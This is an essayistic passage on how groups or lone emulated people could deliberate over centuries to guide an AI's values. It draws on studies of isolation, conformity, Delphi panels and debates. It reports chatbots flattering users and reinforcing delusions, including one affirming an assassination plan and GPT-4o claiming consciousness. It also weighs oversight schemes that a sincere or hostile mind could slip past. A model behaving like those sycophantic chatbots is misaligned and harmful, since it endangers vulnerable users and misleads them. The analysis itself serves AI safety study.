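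*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses Chail, a man who planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. In the month before his arrest, he talked to "Sarai", a chatbot that acted as his girlfriend. He had delusions and heard voices. Sarai's replies affirmed his ideas, which a journal could not have done, and helped him refine his plan.

Part of the reason is how companies train chatbots. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) explains that they typically use users' ratings, which makes the chatbots inclined to agree. A friend, relative or doctor might express doubt, but a chatbot tends to adopt the user's framing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people caught up in such delusions. In 37.5 percent of its messages, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. It also sometimes dismissed evidence against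 the user's beliefs. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so we can infer little about ordinary use from these figures.

Even a careful thinker can suffer from this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a chatbot's flattery can lead a user who updates their beliefs perfectly rationally to become confident of something false. A simpler example shows why agreement is so hard to interpret. Suppose a companion is right 70 percent of the time when judging honestly, but on a share s of occasions says yes just to please. Each time the companion agrees with a claim, the odds that it is true should be multiplied by

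(s + 0.7 × (1 − s)) / (s + 0.3 × (1 − s))

Each time a companion who never flatters agrees with a person, the odds that the person is right multiply by 2.33. Someone who starts out 50 percent sure and hears ten such agreements, each based on separate evidence, should end up 99.98 percent sure. If the companion says yes to please nine times out of ten, the multiplier is only 1.04, and the same ten agreements should leave the person about 60 percent sure. A person who mistook the flatterer for an honest critic would become almost certain on very little evidence.

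Chatbots can be made less agreeable, at least in part. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants rated how two older OpenAI models responded to users with delusional ideas. In some conversations, GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and escalated the delusion. GPT-5 often calmed the conversation, but one rater saw it redirect the user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence.

A designer who gave a lone deliberator an AI companion of this sort out of sympathy could make things worse, because the deliberator would feel they had a second opinion when they didn't. Human emulations haven't been trained to please anyone, but they can learn to. In a community whose members get affection only from each other, people who agreed might be more popular than people who argued, and over a century the whole group could become as agreeable as the chatbot.

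### Centuries, and what a reset could repair

All of this evidence covers very short periods compared with the deliberation that some schemes propose:

| Setting | Length | How many times longer a thousand years would be |
|---|---|---|
| Walpole prisoners (median) | 2 months | 6,000 |
| Colorado study | 1 year | 1,000 |
| NASA crew | 378 days | about 970 |
| Moscow crew | 520 days | about 700 |
| Mother and daughter in Geneva | 10 years | 100 |

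About a tenth of the roughly 48,000 prisoners in solitary confinement in 2021 had been there for three years, according to *Shrinking the footprint of the criminal legal system*, and a few stay for decades. But Luigi and colleagues found that studies seldom recorded the length of isolation consistently, so researchers can't say whether the harm levels off or keeps growing.

Even a small yearly risk becomes large over such periods. Suppose a person in good company has a 1 percent chance of breaking down in any given year. The chance that they get through n years without a breakdown is

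0.99ⁿ

If each person had a constant 1 percent risk of breaking down each year, the chance of staying sane would be 37 percent for a century and about 0.004 percent for a thousand years. Yet a study of six people for 520 days would have a 92 percent chance of seeing no breakdowns. So the crews' success is compatible with a risk that would almost certainly ruin a long deliberation. The risk might fall as people got used to their lives, or rise as they ran out of things to look forward to, and no study has lasted long enough to show which.

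Resetting an emulation to an earlier saved state would make such a risk much easier to accept. A reset could undo exhaustion, depression or delusions that began after the save, including illnesses that no drug can treat. If breakdowns were sudden and obvious, an operator who saved everyone once a year would lose at most a year's work to each breakdown.

Delusions often develop slowly, however. By the time anyone noticed that a deliberator had gone subtly insane, the last fifty saves might contain the same fault. Restoring an earlier one would erase fifty years of thought, including the sound parts, and the person who had lived those years might object to being erased.

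A reset also leaves the causes in place. The differences among the men in Moscow appeared early and persisted, so someone prone to depression would probably become depressed again if they woke up in the same conditions. Resetting one member of a group that shared a delusion would return them to companions who still believed it and were eager to convince them. An operator could reset the whole group, but if its members were as dependent on each other as before, the next member to develop a delusion might pass it on just as easily.

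## Whether a long-lived group stays open to new ideas

A group can stay sane and still stop learning. After a few centuries, its members might agree about everything important, but an operator couldn't tell from their agreement whether they had found good answers or just worn each other down, because people who keep listening to one another can come to agree without learning anything.

### Agreement without evidence

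Becker and colleagues used a version of the averaging model that the statistician Morris DeGroot described in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). In DeGroot's model, each member gives every opinion a fixed weight, and the weights can differ from person to person.

Suppose two emulations are estimating what percentage of fish species can feel pain. A starts at 0 and B at 100. A trusts their own view much more than B's, while B trusts both equally:

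A's new answer = 0.9 × A + 0.1 × B

B's new answer = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × B

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 14 | 30 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 22 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Each round, A closes a tenth of the gap between them and B closes half of it. B therefore moves five times as far as A, so they meet one-sixth of the way from A's starting point to B's, at about 16.7.

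The true percentage doesn't affect this calculation, so they would still settle on 16.7 if it were 80. If they swapped weights, so that B was the stubborn one, they would settle on 83.3. If A ignored B completely, B's estimate would eventually fall to 0. Likewise, if one member of a larger group never changes their view and everyone else gives that view some weight, directly or through others, they all end up agreeing with that member. In a group where nobody dies, that member can hold out long enough for this to happen.

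Real people don't use fixed weights forever. B would probably ask A for reasons, and a careful thinker would notice that A's tenth statement of an opinion adds nothing to the first. But people can easily lose track of this in a group of forty, where they can hear the same opinion again from someone who got it from someone else. More members help only if their starting errors aren't too strongly correlated and no one keeps a large share of the influence.

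### A tradition that outlived its founders

In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell reported an experiment in which a baseless opinion passed from one set of people to the next. Participants watched a still point of light in a dark room, which seems to move because of a visual illusion. Left to themselves, they said it moved about four inches. The researchers placed accomplices in groups to say it moved 15 or 16 inches, then replaced them one at a time with new participants, and kept replacing participants after the last accomplice had gone. The exaggerated estimates lasted for several more replacements before they faded. Newcomers mostly went along with the others, but each tended to guess slightly lower than the people they had learned from.

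MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, repeated this with teenage boys in groups of four, replacing one member after every round. The accomplices' estimates centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others:

| Round | Average estimate, 12-inch groups | Share within 9–15 inches | Average estimate, 18-inch groups | Share within 15–21 inches |
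|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last with an accomplice | 11.8 | 97% | 16.9 | 79% |
| 1st without | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2nd without | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 4th without | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 8th without | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

Groups that never had accomplices averaged between about 4 and 6 inches. The more far-fetched tradition collapsed sooner than the milder one, which lasted surprisingly well. In the fourth round, almost three-quarters of the estimates were still in the accomplices' range. If the longest-serving boy left each time, nobody in that round had ever met an accomplice. There were only two groups of each kind, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

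The traditions faded because new people kept arriving and each formed their own impression of the light. A sealed community gets no newcomers, and moral realists and their critics disagree about whether ethics has anything comparable that people can observe for themselves.

A tradition can last even longer if it has no drawback for the people who follow it. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment in which Karl Weick and David Gilfillan taught groups of three a procedure for a number game. Groups that started with a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation of players. Groups that started with an easy one kept it for all 11 generations, although other procedures were just as easy. Many moral opinions might likewise have no drawback for emulations who will never have to live with the future they are designing.

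MacNeil and Sherif acknowledge that none of the boys cared much how far a light moved. They expect people to hold on to political and religious attitudes for much longer, sometimes for generations after those attitudes have stopped fitting the circumstances.

### What happened when star scientists died

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. The researchers compared these scientists' small fields with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

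After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison. People who had never worked with the star published about 9 percent more, and within five years their extra papers made up for the loss. Most of these people came from other fields. They worked on the field's central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and the number of their papers among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent.

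Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge star scientists, who don't seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. There were also signs that a star's friends could go on discouraging newcomers after the star died, especially where the friends had worked closely together or sat on funding panels, but many of these differences could be due to chance.

The newcomers didn't publish more overall, since they wrote fewer papers in their previous fields. A dominant figure may also help a young field by getting everyone to use the same methods. So the study doesn't show that science needs its leaders to die. It also covers only the life sciences, and may not apply to subjects like philosophy or mathematics, where people often work alone.

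Still, the result is worrying for a community in which nobody dies or joins. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The fields of older stars changed little after their deaths, possibly because those scientists had already lost some of their influence. An emulation that never aged might keep its influence indefinitely. An operator could pause a dominant member for fifty years, which would be a little like a death. But the new ideas in biology came from people trained elsewhere, and a sealed community has no such people.

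Letting in outsiders would bring a different problem, because the turnover that keeps a science open might count as value drift in a deliberation. Biologists can be glad when outsiders take over a field and do it better, since they want to understand cells and don't much mind who does it. But when the goal is to work out what particular people value, it matters more whether newcomers take over.

### When researchers hear less from one another

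A group may be able to keep unpopular ideas alive without changing its members. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They know how well the old one works, so they can learn only from trials of the new one. Each uses the treatment they think is better.

At the start, the four researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only the last two try it. The treatment is in fact better, but by bad luck each of them gets a result that would be one and a half times as likely if it were worse. When all four hear both results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. They all now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tries it again and they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had heard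 only her own result, she would still have been 56 percent confident and would have run another trial.

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers who learned in this way. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the groups reached a conclusion sooner but were wrong more often. When each researcher heard from only two neighbours, a series of unlucky results misled fewer people at once, and somebody usually kept testing the better treatment long enough for the rest to learn that it was better.

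Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the simulation with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage was confined to hard problems. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. In groups of ten whose members each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it had vanished by 52.5 percent. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, these were the results:

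| Who hears from whom | Runs that reached the right answer | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears from everyone | 99.12% | 20 |
| Each hears from two neighbours | 100% | 1,977 |

The slower group could be the better choice when a deliberation has unlimited time and an AI may make its result permanent. Few other situations justify such a delay. A hospital, for example, would hardly wait a hundred times as long to avoid a risk of less than 1 percent.

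Moral questions may well be hard in the way that matters here, since good evidence is scarce and the leading answers can look about equally plausible. Ethics has no clinical trials, and the nearest equivalent is probably developing a theory. If everyone abandons a moral theory because of one bad decade, nobody will look for replies to the objections against it, and it will keep looking weak. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which real communities these models describe, so this is at most a reason for caution.

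They also think there are better remedies than keeping people uninformed. The researchers could share everything, as long as some were stubborn or curious enough to keep testing the treatment that seemed worse. Stubborn people have a different effect in DeGroot's model, where they drag everyone else towards whatever they happened to believe first. Zollman's researchers change their minds because of trial results, whereas A's opinion moved B without any results. A community could benefit from members who are stubborn about what they work on, as long as the others judge the work and don't give in to the persistence. Even then, not every stubborn person is a good influence. Rosenstock and colleagues cite simulations in which some researchers were biased and only wanted to win the others over, and the better-connected groups did better in those simulations.

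The groups whose members heard less from each other were more reliable, but only because isolation kept different people working on different things. None of this favours a lone deliberator. A lone researcher who starts out thinking the new treatment is probably worse will never try it. If starting opinions are random, as in Zollman's simulations, that happens half the time, and some of those who do try it will give up after an unlucky result.

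### Dissenters who mean it

A community whose members had come to agree could appoint a devil's advocate, as Mill recommended for views with no real opponents left. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested how well this works.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a case about compensation and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high figure. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were word for word the same for both groups.

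Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for what they already believed. Sincere dissent did more to make people think about the case in new ways. In a later experiment, Nemeth and her colleagues counted and rated the solutions people came up with, and those who had faced sincere dissent again did better.

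Since the arguments were identical, the difference must have come from what people believed about the person making them. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also said a lone dissenter can free others from the majority's influence even when the dissenter is wrong, because a majority gets its power from being unanimous.

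These experiments measured how people thought, but thinking more about a case doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The participants were also strangers who met for a single session. After two centuries, a community might know its one sincere dissenter's objections so well that they no longer prompted anyone to think further.

A designer would probably struggle to produce sincere disagreement on demand. They could send a member away to study the rejected view for fifty years, hoping the member comes back believing some of it. This might work even with copies. But the designer would be deliberately changing what a person believes, and perhaps what they care about, for the others' benefit.

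### Beliefs that survive their evidence

A lone thinker has no majority to give in to, but people also hold on to beliefs for reasons other than group pressure. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, an unfamiliar task. They told each participant that she had done well or badly, then explained that they had decided the scores at random in advance.

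The participants understood this, but those who had received good scores still thought they were better at the task than those who had received bad ones. Students who had only watched and overheard everything made the same mistake about the person they watched.

Ross and colleagues suspected that people's explanations were part of the cause. A student who hears that she is good at this may remember quickly noticing that a friend was unhappy, and she will still have that memory after the score turns out to be worthless.

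For someone who thinks for a thousand years, this could be a serious fault. Suppose a lone deliberator accepts an argument in the fortieth year, builds on it for two centuries, and then finds a mistake in it. Even after they reject the argument, its influence may remain, because they will have interpreted thousands of books and memories in light of it, and each of those may now seem to support the conclusion independently. They could keep notes of which conclusions depend on which arguments, but they could only record the dependences they noticed.

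Encouragingly, the false impressions generally disappeared when the researchers also explained how such beliefs persist. A designer could give any deliberator the same explanation at the start, but it may not work as well on beliefs that matter more. *When Beliefs Yield*, a series of experiments on resistance to persuasion, concludes that people evaluate evidence in a biased way partly to protect their sense of who they are. This is a reason to expect a conviction someone has held for three centuries to be harder to correct than an opinion about suicide notes.

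Members of a community are just as prone to this, but one of them may never have accepted the bad argument.

### Telling entrenchment from a settled answer

A designer can't identify entrenchment just by counting how often opinions change, because someone already very confident in a view should barely react to one new objection. If they are 99 percent sure and hear an argument they would be three times as likely to hear if they were wrong, their odds should fall from 99:1 to 33:1, which still leaves them about 97 percent sure.

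The difference becomes clear after many objections. Ten independent arguments of that strength would divide the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and leave the person less than 0.2 percent sure. An entrenched person finds a separate fault in each argument and is about as confident after the tenth as before the first. An operator who kept records could look for this pattern, but in ethics nobody can say exactly how strong an argument is, and the deliberators might be right that all ten were bad.

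The direction of the changes is easier to check. Someone who expects the next century's arguments to strengthen their view already has reason to be more confident. So if people are responding properly to what they learn, their confidence should sometimes fall. A community that had examined a thousand new arguments and grown more confident after every one would probably be judging them by whether their conclusions matched its existing view.

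Deliberators could also write down early on what would make them reconsider. Suppose they said in their second century of deliberation that a certain discovery about animal minds would change their view, then made that discovery in the fifth century and explained it away. That would be good evidence of entrenchment. They might have an honest reason for not changing their view, but they would have to explain it.

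Rerunning the deliberation from a saved state could also help, if the operator made a different person the most stubborn member or changed the order of the books. In DeGroot's model, changing the weights that members give one another's opinions changes the answer, so an answer that changed with those weights would depend more on the members' personalities than on their reasons.

The operator could also wake a copy saved on the first day and let it hear the cases for and against the community's view, each from someone who believed it. The copy shouldn't know which side the community had taken, since the boys in the dark room picked up the accomplices' tradition just by hearing what the others said. If several such copies came to agree with the community, the view would look more like a settled answer than a habit. If they didn't, the community could reply, perhaps correctly, that the copies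 hadn't yet thought about the question for long enough.

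## Arrangements that mix solitude and company

Emulated people could think alone for a while, exchange their reasons, and then judge again in private. People who haven't yet spoken to one another tend to make different mistakes and explore different ideas. Discussion then lets them correct the mistakes and combine the ideas. When they judge again in private, they can accept a good argument without having to please whoever made it.

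Researchers have tried several versions of this with ordinary people, mostly on questions with known answers.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method puts questions to a panel of experts who never meet. It began at RAND, an American research institute, in the late 1940s. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four defining features. The panelists are anonymous, they answer over several rounds, a facilitator tells them between rounds what the others think, and the result is the average of their final answers. In the classical version, the facilitator reports the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Panelists outside that range may have to explain, still anonymously, why they disagree with the majority. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

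An earlier review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), counted the studies that compared Delphi panels with other ways of using several people:

| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging people who never interact | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary group meeting | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

The evidence in the first row is weaker than it looks. Only five of the 12 favourable studies found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those may have used the same data. Many of the panelists were students answering questions such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. The review also found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures, so having some rules may matter more than which rules are used.

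What panelists learn between rounds seems to matter. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright asked people to answer the same questions again after seeing either no new information, the group's averages, or the group's reasons without the averages. People who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their answers, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. An operator could apply this to emulations by passing on arguments and withholding the vote count.

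Knowledge of the subject may matter too. In a 1971 study, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own fields and less accurate on others. If nobody is an expert in ethics, repeated rounds might make emulations agree more without improving their answers.

The evidence is less clear on whether people should exchange reasons in writing or in person. A related procedure lets panelists discuss their answers face to face before they make a final judgment alone. In the studies Rowe and Wright cite, this procedure was more accurate than Delphi twice, less accurate once, and about equally accurate three times.

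*Delphi Critique* is much harsher on the method, saying it produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and accepts snap judgments on complex issues. Emulations with centuries to think wouldn't have to make snap judgments. But someone would still choose which arguments each of them saw, just as someone chooses what goes into the briefing for a deliberative poll.

### Searching separately

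There is a stronger reason to start people off alone when they need new ideas than when they are estimating things, as Delphi panels mostly do. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who brainstorm separately and then pool their ideas produce more of them than the same number of people brainstorming together. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe investigated why. Some members may leave the work to others, some may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and everyone has to wait while somebody else is talking. Their experiments suggested that the waiting was the main reason groups produced fewer ideas.

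Emulations who wrote to one another wouldn't have to wait their turn, so they might avoid much of this loss. The fear of looking foolish could be worse for them than for students in a laboratory, because they would have to go on living with the people who read their ideas.

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested whether people could get the benefits of both separation and contact. They gave people a map of 25 cities and asked for the shortest route that visited them all and returned to the start. Each person had 17 attempts at each map, of up to 50 seconds each. People worked in sets of three. Some saw the other two members' latest routes after every attempt, some saw them only after every third attempt, and some never saw them.

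| Contact with the other two | Sets in which someone found the shortest route | Average number of different routes tried |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

People with constant contact copied good routes quickly but stopped exploring. Those with no contact explored more, but their average route was longer. People with occasional contact had about the same average as those with constant contact, and they found the shortest route 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 44.1 percent for those with no contact, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the person with the best route in the set improved more after seeing the others' routes, because a worse route can still contain a good section. These results fit Zollman's finding that limited contact keeps people working on different things.

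The computer displayed the length of every route, so people could see at once whether someone else's was better. Emulations comparing moral theories would have no such number. The periods of separation also lasted only about two and a half minutes, so a designer can't use the experiment to decide whether emulations should meet every year or every century.

In another part of the experiment, people could reload their own best route with one click. They then tried fewer new routes, and about 39 percent of the sets found the shortest one whether they had constant, occasional or no contact. Bernstein and colleagues compare this to constant social influence from a person's own past work. A lone deliberator with perfect notes might get stuck on an old idea in the same way. To prevent this, an operator could lock the notes away for a decade, or restart the person from a state saved before they had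 the idea.

### Averaging small debates

Another way to mix solitude and company is to let people talk in small groups that have no contact with one another. In September 2015, 5,180 people did this at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. They first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions, while a sixth person recorded the results without joining in. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

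The main analysis in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) covered the 280 five-person groups with complete answers. Members answered alone first, then talked for a minute and agreed on a group answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers, which drew on only 20 people, had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers.

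A second chance to think can't explain this, because averaging people's second answers to questions they hadn't discussed reduced the error by less than 3 percent. The groups weren't just averaging their first guesses either, since their answers were more accurate than those from seven simple formulas, such as taking the median or following the most confident member.

The benefit depended on keeping the groups separate. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but moved different groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors could partly cancel. After the debates, averaging the answers of people from different groups gave about 26 percent less error than averaging those of people from the same group. If a designer let fifty emulations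 all talk to one another, they would form one large group and lose this benefit.

The average of the last private answers was more accurate overall than the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. This is some support for asking people to judge again by themselves after a discussion, as deliberative polls do.

In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in online chatrooms with 125 groups of four. The agreed answers had about 39 percent less error than the averages of the members' first guesses. In the chat transcripts, some groups combined their first guesses, while others broke the problem into parts, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a 100-storey building with 3.5 metres per storey. Groups that broke the problem down more tended to be more accurate,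 though the relationship was weak.

The researchers then told some groups to break problems into parts and others to combine their first guesses. The groups that broke problems into parts did better. In a third experiment, with 160 people, this method had an advantage for groups but not for individuals working alone. That counts against a lone deliberator, though someone with years to practise might learn to use the method well.

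A group could break some moral questions into parts in the same way, but voting on the parts could lead to the discursive dilemma that List and Pettit describe.

These experiments used small groups because fifty people can't hold a discussion in one minute. There may be other reasons to keep groups small. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research by Baccini and colleagues in which small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth when their members started out biased.

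### What copying adds

Every group in Buenos Aires had different members, so two groups could disagree because of who was in them or because of what someone happened to say first. With emulations, an operator could tell these causes apart by rerunning the same five people from a saved state with their books in a different order.

Copies could also take risks for one another. Carlsmith imagines his ghosts trying out changes to their own minds while a crowd of copies supervises each one in case the experiment goes wrong. A reader of his essay suggested a stricter version, in which a supervisor sends several copies into a locked room to follow a dangerous line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor reads the conclusion only if every copy passes a lie-detector test while stating that they found no idea that would corrupt whoever read it.

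This test would catch an explorer who knew the idea was harmful and wanted to spread it anyway. But an explorer who completely believed the idea would sincerely describe it as an insight and pass. Supervisors who followed the explorers' reasoning closely enough to notice the problem might come to believe the idea too.

Another suggestion from a forum is to have many possible reflections judge one another, so that less depends on the path any one of them takes. Their combined judgments would decide which reflections counted as legitimate, excluding, for example, one in which a hostile AI had taken over. The person who suggested this wanted the judgments to settle into a stable result but didn't give a formula.

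The choice of formula could matter a lot. Suppose ten runs start with equal weight. Each divides its weight equally among the runs it approves of, and they repeat this until the weights stop changing. Eight broad-minded runs approve of all ten, while the other two approve only of themselves and each other. At every step, the pair keep all their own weight and receive a fifth of everyone else's, so after k steps their share of the total is

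1 − 0.8ᵏ⁺¹

Under this rule, the least tolerant runs start with 20 percent of the power, have 36 percent after one step and 91 percent after ten, and eventually have all of it. A designer could ignore approval between runs that had reached the same conclusion, but would then have to decide how similar two conclusions must be to count as the same.

### Ten groups of five

Suppose a designer has fifty different emulated people and wants to know whether the AI may ever deceive people for their own good. The deliberation could combine several of these methods:

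1. Each person spends ten years alone and records an answer, with reasons.
2. An operator randomly sorts them into ten groups of five. Each group deliberates for a century without hearing from the others, and every member then answers in private.
3. The groups exchange written arguments, without names or vote counts. After another twenty years, everyone answers in private again.
4. The operator restores a copy of each person from the first day. These copies read the best case for each answer, without knowing which answer most groups chose, and record their own verdicts.

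Suppose that at the end of the second step, most members of every group say no. If each group's answer had been a matter of luck, like a coin toss, the chance of all ten matching would be

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

or about 0.2 percent. The answer therefore probably doesn't depend on who happened to dominate a group or what it read first. The same agreement after the third step would be weaker evidence, because by then one brilliant writer could have persuaded all ten groups.

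Agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, even if there is a right answer to find. Complete agreement can even be a warning. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that everyone shares a bias that makes all ten groups wrong. Otherwise, each group independently has an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right then depends on how the groups divide:

| How the ten groups divide | Chance that the majority is right |
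|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | over 99.9% |
| 10 to 0 | 49% |

Ten groups that are each right 80 percent of the time will all be right only about 11 percent of the time if they have no shared bias, but with the bias they will always agree. Unanimity is therefore about as likely to come from the bias as from ten correct answers, whereas a split shows that the bias hasn't determined every group's answer. These numbers are invented, and a real bias would probably leave a few dissenters. Still, a designer should be more suspicious of perfect agreement on a hard moral question than of a large majority.

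Agreement among the ten groups would be even weaker evidence if the designer put copies of the same five people in every group, because all the groups would then share those people's biases.

### What the reviewers could miss

The restored copies are there to catch changes that happened too slowly for the groups to notice. They would probably object if the groups had stopped caring about something that mattered to everyone on the first day, or had started using the word "deceive" in a strange way. They might also remember an objection that the groups had dismissed a century earlier and then forgotten.

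But the reviewers have every blind spot that the fifty people started with. They also see only what the groups wrote down. If a group had come to distrust outsiders, its members might leave that out of their argument because it no longer seemed worth mentioning.

The reviewers could fall for the same bad argument as the groups, which have spent a century learning what persuades people exactly like the reviewers. The reviewers' errors would be closely correlated, so fifty approvals of a clever document might be little better than one. Reviewers copied from people outside the groups would be more independent, so it might be worth keeping ten of the fifty people out of the deliberation.

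Copying also lets an operator keep rewriting a rejected argument and showing it to restored copies that don't remember the earlier reviews. If each version of a bad argument had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty versions passed. A designer would have to limit the number of attempts in advance and count the failures as evidence against the argument.

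### Who sets the timetable

Every timetable makes some conclusions more likely than others. A long period alone gives people time to become attached to their first ideas, whereas early contact helps whichever view is already popular. Research on Delphi doesn't identify a best number of rounds. In one study, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another, estimates improved until the fourth. The researchers could measure this because they knew the right answers, which someone running a moral deliberation would not.

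The stopping rule can also decide the result. If ten groups each tossed a coin, at least eight of the coins would match about 11 percent of the time. A community that kept checking for agreement and stopped as soon as eight of its ten groups agreed might therefore stop by chance, even if its members had learned nothing. A fixed end date avoids this but favours whatever the AI does when the groups haven't agreed. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when panelists have good reasons to differ, but a designer who needs an instruction for the AI would be tempted to add them.

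Whoever writes the questions has a similar influence. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96 percent of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22 percent said they believed in it to the extent of letting radicals hold meetings and express their views. Fifty emulations might likewise answer differently when asked about "deceiving people" than when asked about "keeping a frightening truth from a dying child".

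The deliberators could set their own timetable and questions, but they would need a procedure for that. One of Carlsmith's readers said that different councils of ghosts would give different advice, as would different ways of consulting them and different ways of choosing how to consult them. A designer could try several timetables and see whether the answer changed. Some of these choices also arise with a lone deliberator, since someone has to decide what the deliberator reads and when to stop. But a mixed arrangement requires many more choices, and the designer could influence the result through each of them, even unintentionally.

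### The people in the simulation

The ten groups would live through 6,500 years in total, not counting the reviewers. If emulated people are conscious, a designer who ran ten timetables would be responsible for 65,000 years of conscious experience, most of it spent on runs that might have no effect on the AI.

Deleting a reviewer after three months could be a minor loss or a death. On one view, the person only loses three months of memories, because another copy of them still exists. But that copy has lived for 130 years and may have little in common with the reviewer, who still remembers the first day as recent and may not want to die. The original volunteer may have agreed to this before anyone made the copies, but it isn't obvious that a person can consent to the death of someone who will later have their own reasons to live.

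Pausing seems kinder, since a paused person feels nothing and can wake up. But they may wake to find that their friends have lived fifty years without them. If nobody ever restarts them, pausing is much the same as deletion.

The AI might avoid these problems by reasoning about the deliberation without running it. The person who suggested judging reflections jointly doubts this would work. Accurately predicting a long course of human thought may require a model so detailed that the people in it matter morally as much as anyone else.

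Another proposal is to keep every copy in one large simulation and treat them all very well, including those whose conclusions nobody uses. This would be expensive, because the designer would owe each of them a life after the deliberation ended. It would also make their answers more trustworthy, because copies who knew that the operator deleted unsuccessful groups would have a strong reason to say whatever they thought the operator wanted to hear.

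A lone deliberator avoids most of these problems, because creating only one person leaves no surplus copies to dispose of. A designer who wanted several groups but couldn't look after fifty people indefinitely could run four groups of five, the smallest number that clearly outperformed the whole crowd in Buenos Aires.
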